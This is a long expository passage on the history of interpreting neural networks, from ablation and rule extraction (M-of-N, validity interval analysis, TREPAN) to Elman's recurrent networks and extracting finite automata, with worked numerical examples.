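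Olden and Jackson also devised a test of whether an input's score could be due to chance. One shuffles the target values so that the inputs no longer predict them, retrains the network and records the scores, many times over. An input counts as significant if its score in the real network is larger than 95% of its scores in the shuffled ones. Kingston and colleagues tried a version of this on an artificial time series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

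xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + random noise

They started with the fifteen previous values as inputs and five hidden units, and removed whatever was not significant. After several rounds only the three correct inputs remained, with no hidden units, which is right for a linear relationship. With their better training method, the scores were 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true coefficients.

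An earlier round had produced a network with all fifteen inputs and two hidden units. It predicted the noisy data as well as the final network, with an error of 0.542 compared with 0.544. But its largest scores by far, about 3.5 each, were for the values twelve and thirteen steps back, which play no part in generating the series. Kingston and colleagues concluded that this network had learned the wrong relationship and that this could not be seen from its error. They also report that the two networks' outputs almost coincided on a plot. If so, those two inputs cannot have influenced the output nearly as much as their scores suggest. Perhaps they acted through a saturated hidden unit, one of the cases Mozer and Smolensky had warned about.

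Rankings can also change when a network is retrained. De Oña and Garrido used 858 questionnaires in which bus passengers in Granada rated twelve aspects of the service. They trained 50 networks with six hidden units each, which differed only in their random starting weights, and applied four ranking methods. Under a method based on the slope of the output, any of the twelve aspects could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the network. Averaging over all 50 networks made the four methods agree much better. The average can help a bus company learn what passengers care about, but it does not explain what any one network does.

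Most of these formulas were also designed for shallow networks. The *garson* function in NeuralNetTools, a widely available implementation, accepts only networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* had to extend the formula to cover two hidden layers.

### Redundant units and what removal can establish

Removing a unit avoids many of the problems with weights because it measures an effect on the output. It can still underestimate the unit's importance if another unit can substitute for it. Suppose that two hidden units always have the same activation and the output is σ(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5). When both activations are 1, the output is 1.000. Removing either unit lowers it only to 0.993, so each seems unimportant when tested alone, but removing both lowers it to 0.007.

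Skeletonization partly deals with this by removing one unit at a time and measuring again, so once one twin is gone, the other scores highly. Ranking all the units once and deleting the lowest would remove both. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that performance often stayed good enough after they removed a hidden unit, even without retraining. They inferred that the network had not spread its solution over all its hidden units, but a network with many duplicated units would behave the same way.

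Removing a unit can also overstate its importance. A unit that is always on at the same level carries no information about the input, but removing it subtracts a constant from the input to every unit it feeds and can ruin the output. Its relevance is then high, even though adjusting a few biases would replace it. Holding the unit at its average activation instead of at 0 avoids this error.

Researchers still face these difficulties in much larger networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that when researchers remove an attention head, a component that carries information between positions in a text, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. The effect of removing a component therefore reflects both its absence and how later components respond.

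Experiments on animals show the same complication. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor area quickly returned to normal after researchers silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. Comparing single and joint removals can reveal redundancy, but a network with 80 hidden units already has 3,160 pairs to test.

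Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it affects behaviour, from its causal role, the operation it performs. They argue that to establish a role, researchers should state the operation in advance and predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. A relevance score is too coarse to establish a role. In the illustrative symmetry network, for example, removing unit A causes as many wrong answers as removing unit B, but on different strings.

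## Extracting rules from trained networks, 1991 to 2000: replacing the network with something readable

A relevance score can show that a network depends on an input, but doctors also need to know whether the input raises or lowers the risk, and for which patients. This became a practical problem in the mid-1990s for a large American project that aimed to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. Their neural network had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

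*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but that the researchers decided they were too risky to use on patients. They were concerned because another model, a program that learns if-then rules, had learned from one of the project's data sets that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to send people with asthma home would have put them in danger.

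The team was certain that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have retrained the networks without asthma patients or removed asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but because it gives each input a single weight, the team could correct the error by changing one number. They therefore went ahead with models of this kind.

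How much accuracy they gave up depends on the data set. Caruana and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On one data set, the AUC was 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. On the data from the 1997 paper, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher. Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight models on that data were within one percentage point of each other.

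The rule-based model in the 1997 paper was also fairly large, with an average of 204 rules per rule set and 475 conditions in total. When rules disagreed about a patient, the model took a weighted vote. The advantage of the rules was that a doctor could read any one of them and delete it if it was dangerous.

But this model had learned from the data independently of the network, so it did not explain the network and could miss patterns the network had found. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports, for example, that patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease also had a lower risk, probably because they received care sooner. The rule learner had found neither pattern, though the researchers believe the network had learned both. Rule extraction tries to avoid this problem by deriving the rules from the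 trained network itself.

### One unit at a time

The earliest methods date from 1988. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes a medical system by Stephen Gallant in which every unit is true (+1), false (−1) or unknown (0). To explain why a unit is on, the system adds the inputs that push it up to a rule, starting with the largest weight, until the weights in the rule outweigh all the others.

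Suppose four inputs push a unit up, with weights of 4, 3, 1 and 1. The first input can't keep the unit on by itself, because the other three add up to 5 and can outweigh it. The first two add up to 7 and the last two to 2, so the first two keep the unit on regardless of the others. The rule is "if the first and second inputs are true, the unit is on". Doctors judged the system's rules reasonable, but each rule explains only a single decision.

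A complete description of a unit lists every set of inputs that is enough to turn it on. If all activations are close to 0 or 1, a program can find these sets by adding up weights. It tries single inputs first, then pairs, then larger sets, and keeps each set whose total exceeds the unit's threshold whatever the values of the other inputs. An input with a negative weight appears in a rule with "not" before it.

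The program then chains the rules together. In Bland's exclusive-or network, the output is on if the "not both" unit and the "at least one" unit are on. The first is on if x is off or y is off, and the second if x is on or y is on. Combining these gives four rules. Two are contradictory because they require the same input to be both on and off. The other two, "x and not y" and "y and not x", together describe exactly what the network computes.

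The number of rules soon becomes unmanageable. A unit with five inputs, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −5 turns on when any three inputs are on. There are 10 ways to choose three inputs from five, so it needs 10 rules. A unit that turns on when at least 5 of 10 inputs are on needs 252 rules, and one that requires at least 10 of 20 needs 184,756. Practical programs therefore limited the search. In Towell and Shavlik (1993), *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, a limited version called SUBSET produced about 300 rules for each of two real tasks, and matching the network more closely would have required many more.

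### Rules that count conditions

Each of these long lists is equivalent to one short rule, such as "at least 3 of these 5". Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik noticed that their program's output often contained such lists, and they designed an algorithm, M-of-N, that looks for the short rule directly. Similar weights had already made units readable in a network for bidding in the card game bridge. Baron explains that the network's makers replaced nearly equal weights with their average and found that one hidden unit measured the strength of the hand, while others counted the cards in a suit.

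Towell and Shavlik built their initial network from an existing set of rules instead of starting with random weights. The network had a unit for each term in the rules and large weights on the connections that the rules required. They added other connections with small weights so that training could correct the rules. Before training, the network gave the same answers as the rules, and each hidden unit represented a named term.

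In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik illustrate the algorithm with a unit Z that has seven inputs, A to G. The weights from A, C and F are near 6, the other four are near 1, and the threshold is 10.9.

1. Group the connections with similar weights. Here there is a heavy group of three and a light group of four.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight, 6.1 or 1.1.
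3. Remove groups that make no difference. One heavy input plus all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy inputs already add up to 12.2. The light group can therefore never decide the outcome. In less clear cases, the program removes a group if no training example needs it.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when the unit turns on.
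5. Write the unit as a rule: Z is on if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F is more than 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule where possible, in this case to "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z".

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA tasks. One was to recognise promoters, the places where a cell starts to read a gene, in 57-base strands. The other was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The biological rules they started from classified only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. On new examples, the M-of-N rules made no more errors than the trained networks, while the SUBSET rules made significantly more.

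In early tests, the M-of-N rules were more accurate than the networks. Towell and Shavlik suggested that simplification had removed quirks the networks had picked up from their training examples. When they changed the training to reduce this problem, the networks improved and the difference was no longer significant. The better-supported result is that simplification did not reduce accuracy.

The extracted promoter rules also reflected some biology. The original rules required particular bases in two regions of the DNA and a suitable molecular shape. The extracted rules kept the two regions, accepted imperfect matches and dropped the shape condition. A program that revised the original rules without a network also dropped that condition, so the change probably reflects the data.

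The promoter network had about 3,000 connections, and the extracted rules fit on part of a page. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were still "somewhat murky". Four of the eight rules for the two regions remained weighted sums with a threshold, because the program could not reduce them to simple counts. To apply these four rules, a reader still has to do the same kind of arithmetic as a unit in the network.

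The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off, which a steeper sigmoid can ensure, and that training does not change what a unit stands for. If a unit is named "minus-10 region" before training, the name must still fit afterwards. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings usually stayed stable in their networks, but cited earlier work suggesting that this might not be true in general. They restricted the method to networks built from rules, because networks that start from random weights violate its assumptions. NETtalk started from random weights, and most of its hidden units had no single meaning that a rule could use.

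### Proving a rule with intervals

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents validity interval analysis, which tests whether a rule about the inputs and outputs holds for the whole network, without needing to give hidden units a meaning. The method assigns each unit a range of possible activations and works out how the range of one unit limits the ranges of the others.

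Bland's exclusive-or network, with all its numbers multiplied by ten, can be checked against the proposed rule "if both inputs are at most 0.2, the output is below 0.5". The sum into the "at least one" unit is at most 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so its activation is at most 0.27. The "not both" unit's activation cannot exceed 1. The sum into the output unit is therefore at most 10 + 2.7 − 15 = −2.3, which gives an output of at most 0.09. This proves the rule for every pair of inputs it covers, which testing them one by one could not do.

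The full method works by contradiction. It assumes that the inputs satisfy the rule's conditions but the output is wrong, then narrows the activation ranges forwards and backwards through the layers. It calculates each new limit with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that linear constraints allow. If no possible activations remain, the assumption was false and the rule is correct. The method sometimes fails to prove a correct rule because it treats each layer separately and ignores which hidden activations can occur together.

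Thrun found rules by starting from a single example, which is trivially a correct rule about one point, and widening the range of each input for as long as he could still prove the rule. He tried the method on a network with five hidden units that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Under one rule, a position was safe whenever the second joint was at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less. This rule covered 17.1% of all the arm's configurations.

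Most rules were much narrower:

| Number of rules | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule describes a box with straight sides, but the border between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Large boxes fit far from the border, but the boxes must get smaller as they approach it, and no finite number of them fills the space completely. All 10,000 rules are correct, but the list is not readable. Thrun doubted that any method would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that networks "are their own best description".

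### Growing a decision tree from queries

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik gave up the guarantee of correctness to get a short description. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree. Each internal node tests the input and sends it down one of two branches, and each leaf gives an answer. TREPAN uses the network only to label examples and does not analyze its hidden units. The tree is therefore a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network.

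An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree grows, because each test divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN can create as many additional examples as it needs and have the network label them. It grows the tree as follows:

1. Use the network's answers, instead of the correct ones, to label the training examples.
2. Choose the leaf where a new test could most improve the match with the network. The score of a leaf is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 10% of the inputs and 50% disagreement scores 0.05, and comes before a leaf with 40% of the inputs and 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.
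3. Create random examples that would reach this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 examples there.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then try to extend it to a test of the form "at least m of these n conditions".
5. Repeat until the leaves contain almost only one answer each or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. Their networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. Fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer.

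| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Nodes, C4.5 | Nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

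The TREPAN trees had fewer nodes than the C4.5 trees and were more accurate, although the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant for promoters. A TREPAN node can contain several conditions, so counting nodes makes these trees look somewhat simpler than they are. Measured by the number of conditions, the TREPAN tree for promoters was about twice as large as the C4.5 tree, while the one for protein-coding DNA was less than a quarter as large as its C4.5 counterpart.

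These fidelity figures are less impressive than they look, because two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs by both being right. For promoters, a tree as accurate as TREPAN's but with unrelated errors would agree with the network about 80% of the time, only slightly less than the measured 85.7%.

Agreement on the network's mistakes is more revealing, because people often want an explanation in order to understand errors. *NN2Rules* (2022), a paper on a later extraction method, therefore reports fidelity on those examples separately. One can calculate the same figure for TREPAN from the table. With two possible answers, the tree and the network disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong. For promoters, the network is wrong on 9.4% of the examples, the tree on 12.4%, and they disagree on 14.3%. Both are therefore wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2 = 3.75% of the examples. The tree repeats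 only about 40% of the network's mistakes for promoters, compared with about 90% for heart disease, 83% for the votes and 58% for protein-coding DNA.

So if someone used the promoter tree to find out why the network had misclassified a strand, they would usually be reading the explanation of a different answer. This would not matter to a biologist who only wants an accurate tree. But in a case like the pneumonia study, the purpose is to find the network's hidden faults, and a tree that gives the right answer where the network gives a wrong one does not reveal them.

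The examples that TREPAN creates can also mislead it. It draws each value separately from that variable's usual distribution, apart from the conditions needed to reach the leaf. A made-up patient may therefore have a combination of age and test results that no real patient has. The tree then spends some of its few nodes on matching the network where its behaviour has no practical importance. (Later local surrogate models, such as LIME, imitate a network only around one chosen input.)

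Because TREPAN needs only a classifier's outputs, it works on networks with any number of hidden layers and even on classifiers that are not neural networks. For the same reason, no part of the tree corresponds to a hidden unit. The tree can do well on the prediction test, but it does not address the naming and removal tests.

### Criteria for extracted rules

By 1995 there were enough methods to need a classification. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle provided one in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), and later reviews still use it. It groups methods mainly by how much of the network's internals they use. Decompositional methods, such as M-of-N, extract rules for each unit and combine them. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, use only the network's inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods analyze the hidden units but produce rules that link inputs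 directly to outputs.

They also classify methods by the kind of rule they produce, whether they require a special network or training procedure, how much computation they need, and how good the rules are. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado explain four measures of quality in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). Accuracy compares the rules with the correct answers, and fidelity compares them with the network's answers. Consistency is the degree to which rules from different training runs give the same predictions. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

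Towell and Shavlik showed that their rules for the DNA problems were about as accurate as the networks, but similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20%. Fidelity corresponds roughly to the prediction test and consistency to the retraining test, but none of the four measures corresponds to the removal test. A set of rules could score perfectly on all four without showing what any particular hidden unit contributes.

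The number of rules is also a crude measure of whether people can understand them. The pneumonia rule sets were long, but one alarming rule was enough to change the project's plans. A weighted sum of seven DNA patterns counts as only one rule, but it is hard to follow.

Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended the classification to recurrent networks, from which other researchers had extracted finite automata. They also called for a consistent theoretical basis for what had been scattered experiments. Mostefa Golea, one of the four authors, worked on the theory of how hard rule extraction is.

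### Why short rules may not exist

No algorithm can always succeed, for two reasons. The first is that the extracted rules can be too long to read. The parity networks of 1986 decide whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. They need only as many hidden units as there are digits because they count the 1s, which ordinary if-then rules cannot do. Changing any one digit changes the correct answer, so each rule has to mention every digit and can cover only one string. Describing a network with 20 inputs would take 524,288 rules, one for each string with an odd number of 1s.

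Richer rules, of the form "exactly 1 of these 20", "exactly 3 of these 20" and so on, describe the same network in ten lines. They also shorten the description of the symmetry network, whose hidden units each compare the two halves of the string. Describing one of these units takes seven ordinary rules for six digits and 1,023 for twenty. Rules that count conditions within each mirrored pair reduce these to three and ten. But even the shorter lists don't make it obvious that the unit compares two numbers. Each kind of rule makes some networks easy to describe and others hard, and nobody knows in advance which kind will suit a trained network.

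The second argument is about checking rules. Any logical formula made of "or" clauses joined by "and" can be turned into a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes one clause, and the output unit turns on only when all the hidden units are on. Verifying the rule "the output is always off" therefore requires determining whether any input satisfies the whole formula. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known method solves every case without the time growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every combination is feasible with 20 binary inputs, which have 1,048,576 combinations, but not with 100, which have about 10³⁰.

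These are worst cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier to extract rules from. Towell and Shavlik's networks were easier because they started out as rules. But even for networks with one hidden layer, a method cannot generally extract short, exact rules in reasonable time.

### Rules for deep networks

With more hidden layers, the unit-by-unit approach needs far more rules to describe a unit in terms of the network's inputs. Suppose every unit computes "at least 3 of 5", which takes 10 rules with three conditions each. In the first hidden layer, the conditions are inputs. In the second, each condition is a first-layer unit with 10 rules of its own, so replacing all three conditions turns each rule into 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules, or 10,000 for the whole unit. For a unit in the third layer, the total is 10¹³. Many of these rules would be duplicates or contradictions, but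 a program would have to identify them.

Keeping the rules short in every layer creates another problem. If one layer's rules are slightly wrong, the next layer's rules start from wrong values. Thrun warned that such errors could accumulate in deep networks and saw this as a reason to analyse the network as a whole. If each layer's rules preserved the right result 95% of the time and the errors were independent, ten layers would preserve it about 60% of the time.

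For a long time, researchers rarely tested rule extraction on deep networks. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) compares a new method with TREPAN and another older method on seven data sets. Five of the seven networks had one hidden layer, and the other two had a second hidden layer of three or six units. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that most methods suit shallow networks, although some recent ones try to meet the demands of deep learning. Research on rule extraction was most active in the 1990s, then declined, and has revived as interest in interpretability has grown.

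Some newer work aims for perfect fidelity. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents an exact transformation of a network into a decision tree whose tests combine several inputs. This is possible, for example, when each hidden unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise. For any given set of units that are on, the rest of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a tree can first test which units are on and then apply the right formula. With 20 hidden units there are up to 1,048,576 combinations of on and off, although many may never occur. Each test is also a weighted sum, much like the ones that made the promoter rules hard to understand.

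## Recurrent networks, 1990 to 1996: one hidden layer used again at every step

Rule extraction mostly dealt with networks that receive their whole input at once. A network that receives a sentence one word at a time has to store information about the earlier words. NETtalk avoided this problem with a window of seven letters, but a fixed window limits how much earlier input the network can use. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave the network a memory instead.

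His design, the simple recurrent network, adds a set of context units to an ordinary hidden layer. After each word, the network copies the activation of every hidden unit into its own context unit. When the next word arrives, the hidden units receive both the word and this copy:

h(t) = σ(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

y(t) = σ(V h(t) + c)

Here x(t) is the word at step t, h(t) is the list of hidden activations, y(t) is the output, and W, U and V are tables of weights. For a ten-word sentence, the network uses the same hidden layer ten times, with the same weights. The first word can affect the last output only through the hidden activations in between, as if it passed through ten layers.

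Elman first tried a version of exclusive-or spread out in time. The network received a stream of 3,000 bits, in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it, and had to predict the next bit. Its error fell at every third bit, the only predictable ones. One of its two hidden units came on when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated. Bland's network computed the same function with a "not both" unit and an "at least one" unit, but its two inputs arrived together, so presenting the inputs one after the other had changed the solution.

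### Nouns and verbs from word order

Elman's main experiment of 1990 trained a network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". The vocabulary had 29 words, each with its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked "woman" as a noun or as similar to "girl". The network had 150 hidden units and made six passes through the sentences. Nobody could predict the exact next word, but the network's outputs came close to the frequencies with which each word could follow. The average cosine between the outputs and these frequencies was 0.916, where 1 means that the proportions match exactly.

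Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and applied hierarchical clustering to the averages, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done for NETtalk. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs, and verbs that need an object from those that never take one. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones into groups that included food and breakable things.

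In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with warning that words of the same category could have similar average hidden activations even in a network that had learned nothing. This is because a hidden activation depends partly on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow similar words. Elman responded by clustering the activations for every individual occurrence of a word instead of the averages. He reports that the upper part of the tree stayed the same and that no occurrence fell into another word's branch. He does not report clustering the activations of an untrained network, which would be a more direct check.

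Elman showed how much context matters by replacing "man" with an invented word, "zog", throughout a new set of sentences and running them through the trained network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had never learned anything about the input unit for "zog", so the word's position came from the words before it.

### Grammar as a path through the hidden layer

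A tree of averages contains no information about order. Elman therefore followed the activations from word to word in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991). The sentences now had relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where "feed" has to agree with "boys", not the nearer "Mary". The vocabulary had 23 items, including "who" and a full stop.

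The main hidden layer had 70 units. Elman's diagram also shows a layer of 10 units on either side of it, one compressing the words on the way in and the other expanding them on the way out, so this network was not strictly shallow. The network failed to learn when it received the complex sentences from the start. Elman succeeded by training it first on simple sentences only, then on sets in which 25%, 50% and finally 75% of the sentences were complex.

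After each word, the 70 activations form a point in a space of 70 dimensions, and a sentence traces a path through that space. Elman applied PCA to these points and plotted the paths along a few of the components:

| Principal component | What the position along it distinguished |
|---|---|
| 2 | Whether the main subject is singular or plural |
| 4 | Nouns from verbs |
| 1 and 3 | Subjects from objects, and kinds of verb |
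| 1 and 11 | The main clause from relative clauses at different depths |

The second component works like a memory of whether the main subject is singular or plural. "Boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" contain the same relative clause, but their paths stay apart along this component throughout the clause. They meet only at the main verb, after which the subject's number is no longer needed.

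Components 1 and 11 show the depth of embedding. "Boy chases boy" traces a shape, and each relative clause roughly repeats that shape in a shifted position. The size and direction of the shift indicate how deep the clause is and which noun it describes. After about three levels, the positions became too imprecise. This most harmed sentences with a clause in the middle, because the network had to return to the main subject afterwards.

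These plots showed more about how a network processes its input than NETtalk's tree did, but they depended on what Elman looked for. Mueller and colleagues say that researchers interpreted his networks with the help of carefully crafted data, and his test sentences were nearly identical pairs that differed in one grammatical feature. With 70 components there are 2,415 pairs to plot, and PCA ranks the components by variance rather than by their effect on the output. Elman found that the pattern for embedding held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, so it is less likely to be a coincidence.

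He did not test his interpretation by changing the activations. If the second component stores whether the subject is singular or plural, moving the activations along it in the middle of "boy who boys chase" should make the network predict a plural verb.

### From activations to a finite automaton

Other researchers wanted a complete description of a recurrent network and chose tasks for which one exists. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its next state. At the end of the string, it accepts or rejects the string depending on its state. The sets of strings that such machines can recognise are called regular languages.

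A trained network can use many different activation vectors for the same state. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on strings from a finite-state grammar. The network could become a perfect recogniser, yet its hidden activations encoded information about the entire path through the grammar. Extracting the states therefore requires grouping the many activation vectors that play the same role.

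Giles, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this by clustering the activations of networks that had learned small regular grammars from examples of correct and incorrect strings. They used second-order networks, in which each input symbol in effect selects its own table of weights. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, extracted automata from similar networks in the same year. Giles's group described its procedure more fully in a journal paper of 1992:

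1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into equal parts, which cuts the activation space into boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial activations, and treat the box that contains them as the start state.
3. Feed in each possible symbol and note which box the activations move to. If the box is new, add it as a state.
4. Repeat step 3 for every new box until no more appear.
5. Mark each state as accepting or rejecting according to the network's output there.
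6. Minimise the automaton by merging states that no future input can tell apart.

Parity makes a good example because its automaton has only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. The illustrative network below has two hidden units, a and b. At each step it computes the exclusive-or of the new digit x and the parity so far:

a = σ(4(x + a′ − b′) − 2)

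b = σ(4(x + a′ − b′) − 6)

answer: "odd" if a − b is more than 0.5, otherwise "even"

Here a′ and b′ are the activations from the previous step, and both start at 0. Unit a comes on for "at least one" and unit b for "both". Cutting each activation at 0.5 gives four boxes, and the network visits three of them. The table follows the first point to arrive in each box:

| Box | First point (a, b) | Answer | Next box after 0 | Next box after 1 |
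|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: both low | 0.00, 0.00 | even | P | Q |
| Q: a high, b low | 0.88, 0.12 | odd | Q | R |
| R: both high | 0.99, 0.74 | even | P | Q |

P and R give the same answer and lead to the same boxes, so they are equivalent whatever digits follow. Merging them leaves the two-state automaton for parity. Cutting each activation into three equal parts again gives three boxes, and cutting it into four gives six, but both reduce to the same two states.

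### Automata that outperformed their networks

The usual test languages were seven sets of strings of 0s and 1s that Masaru Tomita had proposed in 1982. One set contains the strings without three 0s in a row, and another contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. In the 1992 paper, Giles's group reported that some extracted automata classified unseen strings better than the networks they came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, also found cases where the rules did better than the network.

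*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) explains why networks can perform worse on long strings. The network's internal representations of the automaton's states are unstable, so small deviations, which the automaton itself does not have, build up as the network reuses the same layer at each step.

The parity network has this fault. After a single 1, the difference a − b is 0.76, and the network correctly outputs "odd". Each 0 that follows should not change the answer, but the difference shrinks to 0.69, then 0.64, then 0.61. After the eighth 0 it is 0.49, and the network wrongly outputs "even". The extracted automaton gives the right answer for any number of 0s, because it records only that a 0 leads from Q back to Q.

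This is good for someone who wants a parity checker, but the automaton does not show its network's main weakness. Similarly, the TREPAN tree for promoters did not show most of its network's mistakes.

Some trained networks were much more stable. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994), networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, even strings up to 1,000 symbols long.

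### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), John Kolen argued that extraction could find states that were not there. He counted two conditions of a system as the same state only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and activations that are close together don't necessarily do that.

He showed this with a network of three recurrent units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some gave A and others B. By the fiftieth, they had spread across the whole region the network's state moves through, as is characteristic of chaos.

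In one of Kolen's simpler examples, a number between 0 and 1 doubles at every step and loses its whole-number part, and an observer writes down A, B or C for the lower, middle or upper third. Starting from 0.10 gives A, A, B, C, B, while starting from 0.11 gives A, A, B, C, C. An observer who put both starting points in one box would conclude that the system sometimes behaves randomly, although every step follows a fixed rule. With smaller boxes, sequences that start in the same box would still diverge, but after more steps.

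Kolen's other objection is that the observer's choice of boxes can determine what kind of machine the system appears to be. He imagined a point moving around a circle at a constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is on the left and "r" if it is on the right, which produces runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly the same length. The runs from points with many different speeds together form a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because recognizing it requires matching two counts of any size. Dividing the circle into three regions instead of two produces a language in a more complex class.

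The circle is neither a trained network nor a single system, since each speed on its own produces at most three kinds of run. But the same objection applies to the parity network. Cutting its activations at 0.75 instead of 0.5 puts the point (0.74, 0.05), which the network reaches after "10", in box P, and the point (0.99, 0.74), which it reaches after "11", in box Q. The extracted automaton then answers "odd" whenever the last digit is 1, so the same network has produced two automata for different languages.

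Comparing outputs on the string "11" exposes this particular error, because the network outputs "even" and the second automaton outputs "odd". Giles and Christian Omlin later used this kind of comparison to choose among automata. They had found that different partitions of one network could produce different automata, all consistent with the training strings. As a rule of thumb, they used the coarsest partition whose automaton classified the whole training set correctly. This rule selects a good model of the language, but agreement on a finite set of strings does not show that the network has the automaton's states.

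Kolen accepted extraction as a way to design an automaton, if the designer then discarded the network. He objected to treating the automaton as an explanation of the network.

### When a network does have states

Some researchers responded by changing the networks. Das and Mozer assumed that the task needs a finite set of states and treated each activation vector as one of these states plus noise. Their network learned to recover the state during training. Kolen also discusses a 1993 design by Zheng Zeng and colleagues that replaced the continuous activations with a step function. These networks have separate states because their designers required them, so the automata extracted from them are weaker evidence of what an ordinary network does.

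In 1996, Mike Casey proved that if a recurrent network performs a finite-state computation on strings of every length, even when small errors disturb its activations at each step, then its activation space must contain a separate region for each state of the smallest automaton that performs the task. Under these conditions, a partition that separates the regions reflects the network's structure and not just the observer's choices. Casey also showed that a network with such noise cannot perform anything more complex than a finite-state computation, although he had to correct this proof in 1998.

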